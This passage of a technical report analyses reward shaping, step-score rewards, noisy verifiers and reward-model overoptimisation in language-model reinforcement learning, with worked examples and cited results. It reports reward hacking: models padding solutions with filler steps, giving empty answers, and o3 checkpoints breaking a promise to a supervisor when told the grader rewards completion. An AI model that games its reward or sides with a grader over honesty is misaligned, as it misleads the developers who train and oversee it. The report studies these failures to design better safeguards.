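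Their theorem adds little support. It bounds the variance of the return by 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at their discount factor of 0.999. Even without the theorem, a single reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, leaving aside the drift penalty.

### The drift penalty

The penalty for drifting from the reference model looks more like shaping, because PPO implementations often add it at every token. Pan and colleagues class it as a token-level reward. For token yₜ, the added reward is

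−η log(π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ))

where η is the strength of the penalty. We can even write it as a difference in potential, with Φ(sₜ) equal to the total penalty so far. Suppose three tokens have log-ratios of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and η = 0.1. The potential goes from 0 to −0.05, −0.07 and −0.10, and each change is that token's penalty.

The shaping theorem requires the potential to end at zero, but this one ends at −0.10. Meeting that requirement would mean adding back the whole 0.10 at the last step, which would cancel the penalty. The potential also depends on the policy, so it changes as the policy learns. The penalty therefore changes the optimum.

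That change is useful when the learned score is flawed. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the policy's reward-model score fell but its win rate improved.

### A learned addition to the reward model

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, claims to add a learned term without changing the optimal policy. The method, MeRLa, trains the policy on

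R̂(x, y) = R(x, y) + αΦ(x, y)

where R is the reward model's score and α is 0.3. Here Φ is not a potential but the whole added term: a small network reads numerical summaries of the prompt and the finished response and outputs one number. Chu trains it in advance on 64 auxiliary tasks, using three losses. The first is the Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the total score. The second spreads the scores out. The third keeps Φ close to a sum of potential differences:

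Σ [γφ(x, y up to token t) − φ(x, y before token t)]

This sum can affect the choice of policy, because the policy chooses the last state, which is the finished response. The proof rules this out on the grounds that the sum depends only on the first and last states. Without discounting, the sum equals φ(finished response) − φ(prompt), a form that any function of the response has, and nothing in the formula sets φ to zero at the end.

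Chu acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only when the third loss is zero, and reports a final loss of 0.0034. Even with a loss of zero, the guarantee would not hold without the condition on the ending.

If MeRLa satisfied that condition, its added term would be the same for every response to a prompt, so GRPO would cancel it and the Bradley–Terry loss would ignore it. The network instead learns to distinguish between responses to the same prompt, which makes it a second reward model in this report's terms. For example, if two responses have base scores of 1.2 and 1.0 and added terms of 0 and 2, the second response now scores higher.

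With GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MeRLa raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, from 84.3% to 90.8%, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 44.5% to 53.4%. The AlpacaEval gain was smaller, from 88.5% to 92.0%, when the base reward combined five models trained on different qualities, as one would expect if the added network supplies information that the base reward lacks.

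The paper also argues that MeRLa can't reduce expected performance, because the optimal policy stays the same. This doesn't follow, since a second reward model can be wrong in the same ways as the first. The obvious control would be an ordinary second reward model, trained on the same auxiliary tasks and added with the same weight.

### Moving a final score to earlier steps

Redistribution is more likely than reshaping to leave the objective unchanged, because it can keep each response's total reward the same. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) developed the idea in *RUDDER* for tasks with long-delayed rewards. They train a network to predict an episode's return at every step, then reward each step with the change in that prediction.

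In the three-step maths solution, the predictions would be 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, so the changes are +0.3, −0.7 and −0.1. If the first step also receives the initial 0.5, the rewards add up to 0, the actual return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this redistribution keeps the expected return of every policy the same, so the optimal policies don't change. They also prove that the ideal reward for a step is the difference between consecutive Q-values. The expected future reward is then always zero, so an agent can learn which actions are good just by averaging the immediate rewards.

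They contrast their method with potential-based shaping, which keeps the delayed reward and adds to it. For a language model, the two are largely equivalent, because any redistribution that preserves the total reward is potential-based if each token's reward depends only on the text so far.

On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER was exponentially faster than the shaping methods tested. It also improved PPO's scores on Atari games, mostly those with delayed rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes later variants. One divides the return equally among the steps, and another fits step rewards so that their sum approximates the return. The second preserves the objective only to the extent that the fit is accurate.

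Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the final score r among tokens without training a separate predictor. They use the attention weights that a transformer reward model already computes, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's internal summary of the response. These weights add up to 1. Token t receives m × wₜ × r, where wₜ is its weight, and the last token also receives (1 − m) × r. A larger m moves more of the score to earlier tokens.

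The paper presents this as potential-based shaping, with a potential equal to r times the sum of the weights so far. However, r and the weights are known only once the response is finished, so the same partial response can have different "potentials" depending on how it continues. Each response's rewards still sum to r, which is a simpler reason why the objective doesn't change.

The learning algorithm can still go wrong. PPO credits a token only with rewards that arrive from that token onwards, on the assumption that a later choice can't affect an earlier reward. Here it can. Suppose the first token is fixed and the second is either A or B:

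| Second token | Score of the response | Attention weights | Reward at the second token, m = 1 | Reward at the second token, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.475 |

With m = 1, PPO learns to choose B, even though A leads to a response with twice the score. Leaving half of the score at the end fixes this in this case. Arjona-Medina and colleagues preferred changes in prediction partly because the two alternatives they considered used information from later in the sequence.

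I invented these weights to illustrate the problem, and the experiments show no sign of it. On a dialogue task, the average reward during training was 6.55 with attention weights and 5.78 with the whole score given at the end. A separate judge model preferred the responses of the model trained with attention weights 69% of the time. But dividing the score equally among the tokens gave an average reward of 6.44, so most of the gain in reward came from spreading the score. On summarisation, the differences were within the margin of error. Spreading helped most with long responses, where training on a single final score often became unstable.

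*SCAR* (2025) criticises attention weights as a heuristic and instead divides the score among text segments according to their Shapley values. A segment's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score over every order in which the segments could be added. Suppose segment A alone scores 1, segment B alone scores 2, and both together score 5. A contributes 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is 2. B's value is 3, and the two values add up to the full score of 5. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) states a policy-invariance theorem for this method. The totals stay the same, but a segment's value can depend on text that comes after it, so the A-and-B problem could arise here too.

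*RED* (2024) also divides a score for the whole response among its tokens and appeals to potential-based shaping.

### Why adding step scores rewards extra steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually by estimating whether the step is correct. If these scores are added to the final reward, every step with a positive score raises the total, whether or not the solution needs that step.

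*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that exploited this. In one response, five sensible steps each scored between 0.93 and 0.98, for a total of 4.78. The model then added a long run of meaningless steps, some only a single word or an emoji, with scores such as 0.20 and 0.12, which brought the return for the whole response to 146.42.

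Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct solved 24.9% of MATH problems before PPO training and 30.6% after training with a reward for correct final answers alone. When step scores were added to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the data. Adding the score of a model that predicts whether the final answer is correct left accuracy at 30.6%, presumably because the reward already reflected whether the answer was actually correct.

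One remedy, Clip, keeps extra steps from raising the total reward by replacing each step's score q with min(q − c, 0) for some cutoff c. With a cutoff of 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and one that scores 0.3 earns −0.5. Clip still changes the objective, because a correct solution earns less if any of its steps scores below the cutoff.

Their other remedy, Delta, gives each step an added reward equal to its score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step instead keeps its own score, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, the added rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The added rewards sum to the first step's score, here 0.9, however many steps follow.

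Delta doesn't quite meet the potential condition, because the policy chooses the first step and can raise the total by choosing one with a high score. Delta also leaves some incentive for filler. The added rewards from step k onwards sum to that step's own score, and the matching deduction falls on the previous step, so a filler step with a high score can still look better than a useful step with a lower one.

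Both remedies stopped the collapse. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% when only correct answers were rewarded. Gao and colleagues found somewhat larger gains when they sampled responses at random instead of always taking the most likely token, but the step scores still added little beyond what the answer key provided.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives another formula, in which a step's reward is the logarithm of its probability of being correct. This reward is never positive, so extra steps can't raise the total, and the formula favours short solutions instead. Twenty steps that are each 95% likely to be correct receive a total of −1.03, while ten receive −0.51.

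Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum of step scores with the minimum, so a solution is scored by its worst step and adding a step can't raise the score. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. The untrained model scored 39.5%. With summed step scores, the run collapsed after 25 training steps and the average fell to about 30%. With the minimum, the model reached 49.3% at its best checkpoint without any answer key, compared with 48.3% for training on correct answers.

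A model can also exploit the minimum as an objective. After 270 steps, the model began giving empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you", which contain no incorrect step. Including correct answers for a tenth of the problems in training prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. That is 5 points higher than training on correct answers alone, but 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark, AMC23.

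### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward a step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They estimate this chance by having a second policy, the *prover*, complete the solution many times from each point. If the prover succeeds 60% of the time before a step and 75% after it, the step's reward is 0.15. Restating the question doesn't change the success rate, so its reward is 0. When they instead used a strong prover and rewarded its success rate directly, the trained model only rephrased the question, because the prover could nearly always succeed from there.

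Write A^μ for the progress under the prover μ. Over a complete solution, the progress adds up to

Σ A^μ = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − (the prover's success rate at the prompt)

Adding α times this sum to the final reward would multiply the reward for a right answer by 1 + α and subtract a constant that depends on the prompt. If the algorithm credited each step with all later progress, the prover would act only as a baseline, and the average update would point in the same direction as before.

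Setlur and colleagues use a different update, which credits a step only with its own progress:

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

Q^π is the chance that the policy in training succeeds after the step. If the prover is that same policy, this again only rescales the ordinary update. A different prover can change which step the update favours. Suppose the policy succeeds 20% of the time after step A and 40% after step B, while the prover succeeds 90% of the time after A and 50% after B. With α = 5, the value they used for their smaller model, A's score exceeds B's by −0.2 + 5 × 0.4 = 1.8.

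This can help if the policy can learn to finish what the prover can finish, because the policy then explores promising steps that it can't yet complete. But if A is still worse once the policy is fully trained, the update can keep favouring it. Their theory therefore requires a prover that distinguishes between the policy's steps and doesn't disagree too much with the policy about which are good.

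On maths problems, Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters were over 7% more accurate when trained with progress rewards than when trained on final outcomes alone, and they reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training steps. Of the two provers tested, the weaker one worked better for both models. A prover that is too strong succeeds from almost any point in a solution, so its success rate hardly changes from one solution step to the next. The gains from progress rewards are much larger than the gain from Delta, though the experiments used different models and algorithms.

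| Method | Added or replacement term | Is the optimum preserved? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| True potential | Φ(s′) − Φ(s), zero at the end | Yes | None with one centred advantage per response |
| PAR | σ(r − r_ref) replaces r | The best response to each prompt is, but not the optimum with a drift penalty | Win rate after one pass: 70.8%, against 0.1% |
| Drift penalty | −η log(π / π_ref) at each token | No, by design | A coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.01 improved the win rate |
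| MeRLa | αΦ(x, y), a learned score for the response | No | AlpacaEval with GRPO: 84.3% to 90.8% |
| RUDDER | Change in the predicted return replaces the delayed reward | Yes, if the expected totals stay the same | Higher Atari scores, mainly with delayed rewards |
| Attention weights | m × wₜ × r at each token | Yes for the totals, but PPO's updates can favour a worse response | Average dialogue reward: 5.78 to 6.55 |
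| Summed step scores | q at each step | No | MATH: 11.2%, against 30.6% without them |
| Delta | q minus the next step's q | Not quite, because the first step's score remains | MATH: 30.7%, or 31.4% with Clip |
| Minimum step score | The lowest q replaces the sum | No | Five-benchmark average: 39.5% to 49.3% |
| Progress under a prover | αA^μ for the current step only | Not in general | Over 7% more accurate than outcome rewards |

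## How errors in each kind of signal change the trained policy

Suppose the true reward on a maths question is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A scorer gives extra credit for the phrase "it clearly follows that", which appears only in wrong answers to this question. The effect of this mistake depends on how the designers use the scorer.

A reward model might give 1 to right answers, 1.2 to wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, and 0 to other wrong answers. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy that earns the most reward gives a wrong answer with that phrase every time.

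When a verifier accepts 80% of right answers but 90% of wrong answers that contain a particular phrase, Youden's index for these two kinds of answer is J = 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so training favours the wrong answers with the phrase. Correcting for the verifier's average error rates doesn't help, because the correction treats all accepted answers alike and can't change which kind receives more reward on average.

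The same mistake leaves the best policy unchanged if it is made in a potential that rises by 1.2 when the phrase appears. The potential has to return to zero at the end of the response, which subtracts 1.2 from the reward at the last token. The total reward is therefore still 0 for a wrong answer with the phrase and 1 for a right answer.

### Why the sign of Youden's index decides the direction

Random errors are the simplest kind to analyse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how GRPO responds to a verifier that flips its verdicts at random. Let p be the model's chance of answering a question wrongly, ρ₀ the false positive rate and ρ₁ the false negative rate, so that J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. The average verdict is

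q = (1 − ρ₁)(1 − p) + ρ₀p = 1 − ρ₁ − Jp

In a large group, an answer's advantage is its verdict minus q, divided by the standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantages are therefore

Right answer: (1 − ρ₁ − q) / σ = Jp / σ

Wrong answer: (ρ₀ − q) / σ = −J(1 − p) / σ

To get from advantages to a speed, suppose a single parameter z sets the chance of a wrong answer through p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Raising z changes the log-probability of a wrong answer at the rate 1 − p, and that of a right answer at the rate −p. Weighting each rate by the answer's probability and advantage gives the average update to z:

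p(1 − p) × (−J(1 − p) / σ) + (1 − p)(−p) × (Jp / σ) = −p(1 − p)J / σ

Since p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as z, the result for a learning rate η is

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive when p lies strictly between 0 and 1. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero. If J is negative, the share rises toward one, and if J is zero, it does not change on average. The size of J affects how fast the share changes. For a question the model solves half the time, with equal error rates in both directions, σ is 0.5 whatever the error rate, so the share changes half as fast with a verifier that has J = 0.5 as with a perfect one.

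Late in training, false negatives can greatly slow learning, even if they change its "rate, not fate", as Rad and colleagues put it. With no false negatives, σ shrinks along with p, and the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t², where t is training time. If there are any false negatives, σ stays above zero and the share falls only as 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors tenfold then means multiplying the training time by about ten, instead of about three.

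To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the verdicts of a test suite. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with no drift penalty. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | Change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
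| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% | −12.6 points |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The sign of J predicted the direction of change every time, but the equation predicted the speed less well. For a question that the model solves 13% of the time, roughly its starting accuracy, the equation implies that training with J = −0.1 should change the model about a fifteenth as fast as training with perfect verdicts, but it wiped out almost all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that a deteriorating model may write responses that exceed the length limit and automatically score zero. This would add false negatives and lower J further.

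Of the two runs with J = 0.3, the one with false negatives did better. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their late-training rates, but those rates favour the run without false negatives. The early part of training explains the result better. At 13% accuracy, σ is much smaller when the verifier makes only false negatives, so the equation predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast. The runs were too short to show whether noisy and clean training would end at the same accuracy.

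### A test suite that accepts wrong programs

A real test suite that accepts a wrong program once will normally accept it every time, rather than changing its verdict at random. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how such errors affect training. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and success criteria before collecting the data.

The problems came from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extension, MBPP+, adds about 105 more per task. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the tasks, using GRPO for 400 steps with five random seeds. One version earned reward for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones, with everything else the same. Zhang then used extra tests to score both versions on 292 unseen tasks.

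The version trained on the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On the unseen tasks, the other version finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. This result was well within the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set as the acceptable limit, though a smaller loss remains possible.

The model didn't learn to exploit the weak tests either. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and detected no increase in this share, although for one of them the statistical test would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

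Zhang's audit confirmed that 48% of these programs were wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. Many of the others failed because of invalid inputs or faults in the extra tests.

Wrong programs persisted during training, although the equation predicts that they will die out when the average J is above zero, and a weak suite's average J is usually well above zero. A plausible reason is that some wrong programs always pass the suite. If a right program also always passes, J = 1 − 1 = 0 for that pair, and training favours neither. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, all the accepted programs were false positives, so some updates did favour wrong code. Most of the time, though, the suite at worst treated right and wrong programs equally.

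A tie may not last under longer training. Rad and colleagues show that GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever correct solution was most common at the start. It should likewise tend to concentrate on a wrong program that the test suite always accepts, if that program is more common at the start than the correct one.

### Errors that depend on the answer

The scorer in the opening example is more dangerous than a leaky suite because it accepts some wrong answers more often than right ones. It can also look reliable at first. Suppose the verifier accepts only 10% of wrong answers without the phrase, and a tenth of wrong answers contain it. The overall false positive rate is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so J is 0.8 − 0.18 = 0.62 and accuracy rises. But training also makes the phrase more common among the remaining wrong answers. Once seven eighths of them contain it, the false positive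 rate reaches 0.8 and J falls to zero. After that, accuracy declines, although the verifier hasn't changed.

An error rate measured before training can become outdated during training. Majority-vote rewards can also collapse, because the policy's own answers determine which answers earn a reward.

Zhang cites two experiments that show the same contrast. Plesner and colleagues found that random errors in up to 15% of verdicts did little harm to training. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false positives in arithmetic tasks could limit learning or cause it to collapse, and that the pattern of errors mattered more than their overall rate.

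### Overoptimising a reward model

Reward models can produce the same rise and fall. Suppose the starting model in the opening example gives right answers 50% of the time, wrong answers with the phrase 5% of the time and other wrong answers 45% of the time. The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty gives these results:

| Penalty strength | Right answers | Wrong answers with the phrase | Average score |
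|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 69% | 8% | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 82% | 16% | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 42% | 1.08 |
| 0.05 | 15% | 85% | 1.17 |
| None | 0% | 100% | 1.20 |

The score rises all the way down the table, but accuracy peaks at 82%. At first, most of the gain comes from replacing ordinary wrong answers with right ones. When few ordinary wrong answers are left, the only way to raise the score further is to replace right answers with wrong ones that contain the phrase.

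Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons between responses labelled by the gold model, then optimised GPT-3 models against these smaller reward models, either with PPO or by choosing the best of n responses.

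With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

Best of n: R = d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero when d = 5. Larger reward models delayed or softened the decline, and more data generally did too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but peaked after almost the same amount of drift.

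Reinforcement learning drifted much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so a drift limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning worked much like stopping early. The penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given amount of drift, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain the decline. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward. A response that scores 2 points above average then has a true reward about 1 point above average, so selecting for higher scores still raises the true reward, but only half as much as the score. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be worse among the highest-scoring responses, as they are with the phrase.

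Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. A correction for response length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

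The newest measurements, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), concern how much data a given amount of optimisation needs. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve, the best of 2M is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average, and no method that relies only on those comparisons can do better on average. A KL divergence of K separately limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. The achievable gain therefore grows with the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. Developers should let the KL limit grow with log M, because a tighter limit wastes data and a looser one risks overoptimisation.

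They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed a √log M curve, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with error-free labels and about 95% to 96% when random errors changed a third of them. This growth is slow, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √log M by only 40%. For the smallest reward models, a plain log M curve fitted about as well.

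Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and they used no human labels. Their theory also assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, whereas developers rely on reward models to generalise. The advice about drift limits is sensible, but it does not give an exact limit for a PPO run.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

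Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly, but policy gradients also depend on the size of the gap between the two scores. A reward model that gives 0.501 to every good response and 0.500 to every bad one is perfectly accurate, yet it produces tiny policy updates.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, formalise this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across a policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement, in either the true reward or the learned score, is at least proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

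Their main experiment trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters and again used a strong reward model as the true reward. In one copy of that reward model, they shrank the gaps between rewards without changing the rankings, so the copy was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11. Policies trained on this copy improved much more slowly than those trained on a reward model that had a variance of 0.63 but ranked only 66% of the policy's response pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

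Across the reward models tested, the correlation with true improvement after one pass was 0.83 for variance and −0.40 for accuracy. The negative figure partly reflects the deliberately compressed model, so it doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. An average of the two measures had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because policies trained on imperfect scores stop improving sooner and may get worse.

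The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy. A reward model that clearly separates one policy's responses may give nearly equal scores to another's, and Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model depended on the starting policy. This helps explain why a benchmark with a single ranking predicts training results poorly. Their main experiments used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores. GRPO does, which should undo much of the effect when scores are simply compressed, but would also amplify any noise in the small gaps between them.

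### Policies that learn what the grader wants

A policy can discover a flaw in its reward signal by trial and error, but a capable language model might also infer what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. They looked for it in four checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training.

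One test used two copies of a checkpoint, each fine-tuned on a different set of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, an automated grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to finish.

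A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The effect of the grader's described preference therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The researchers ran similar tests with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Two of the four main evaluations gave mixed evidence, and all the checkpoints came from a single training run. But a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on unit tests showed the same tendency. On one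 style choice, the grader's supposed preference shifted that version's behaviour by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

If this tendency is common, measured error rates become less useful. An ordinary policy has to produce the confident phrase by chance before training can reinforce it, but a reward-seeking policy that has learned what the grader rewards could start using it immediately, including on new tasks. Zhang's small models showed no sign of learning to exploit their tests, but that is weak evidence that a model like o3 wouldn't.

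### Valid potentials that slow learning

A valid but badly shifted potential can keep an agent from finding the best policy in a reasonable time. This happened in Müller and Kudenko's Cart Pole experiment, even though agents learned the task well without shaping.

The reward at the end of an episode probably explains this. With a discount factor of 0.99, lowering every potential by 100 adds 100 − 99 = 1 to the reward for each ordinary step. The potential must still be zero once the pole falls, so the reward for the step on which it falls rises by 100. An agent that balances the pole forever also gets an extra 100 in total discounted reward, so the ranking of policies is unchanged. But the untrained networks usually predicted future rewards between −1 and 1, so the agent initially estimates a much higher return from dropping the pole than from keeping it up.

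This kind of failure can occur even when the advice is good. The same potential sped up learning when the researchers raised it or left it unshifted instead of lowering it.

### Matching safeguards to errors

Averaging reduces error when scores scatter around the right value. It does not correct the error caused by the confident phrase, because averaging more scores for the same answer only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score, 1.2.

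A noise correction suits random errors with known rates. When J is positive, such errors mostly slow training, so training for longer may work just as well. The correction matters more when J is negative for every kind of wrong answer, because dividing by a negative J reverses the verdicts. It can't help when only some wrong answers score higher than the right ones.

Fresh labels are a suitable fix when a reward model misjudges new kinds of responses. Razin and colleagues compared a reward model trained on the starting policy's own responses with one trained on responses from an existing dataset. The model trained on the policy's responses ranked 66% of the policy's response pairs correctly, compared with 59% for the other model. On the dataset's pairs, it ranked only 63% correctly, compared with 76%. Fresh labels don't fix the error if the labellers also like the phrase. The equivalent fix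 for a test suite is to repair its tests. Zhang estimates that fixing the suites of the 18 worst tasks out of 250 would remove about half of the false positives.

A KL limit suits a signal that is right about most responses but wrong about a few rare ones. In the example with the phrase, a penalty strength of 0.3 kept most of the benefit. But the limit can't make a misleading signal useful. Rad and colleagues show that when J is negative, a KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing completely, but the policy still settles at a mixture with more wrong answers than the reference model gives.

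Ensembles, which combine several scorers, help with errors that the scorers don't share. If two reward models score the phrase 1.2 and a third scores it 0, the average is 0.8, which is below the 1 for a right answer. If all three learned from labellers who like the phrase, combining them doesn't remove the error. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, though one found that they didn't eliminate it. In the RLME experiments, averaging four evaluators didn't prevent collapse.

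| Safeguard | Error it suits | Error it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Random scatter around the true reward | Any consistent bias |
| Noise correction | Random flips with known rates | Errors that depend on the answer |
| Fresh labels | Poor scores for new kinds of response | Mistakes that the labellers share |
| KL limit | Rare responses with inflated scores | A signal that is misleading from the start |
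| Ensemble | Mistakes that differ between scorers | Mistakes that the scorers share |

Shaping needs other precautions, mainly a potential of zero wherever an episode ends and an offset that suits the agent's initial value estimates. These safeguards are less suited to reward-seeking. Better labels and verifiers leave the policy fewer errors to exploit, but Højmark and colleagues suspect that further training may only teach a reward-seeking model what its graders check. When the grader and the developers' wishes agree, a model that follows either one earns the same reward, so the reward signal cannot favor the model that follows the developers' wishes.
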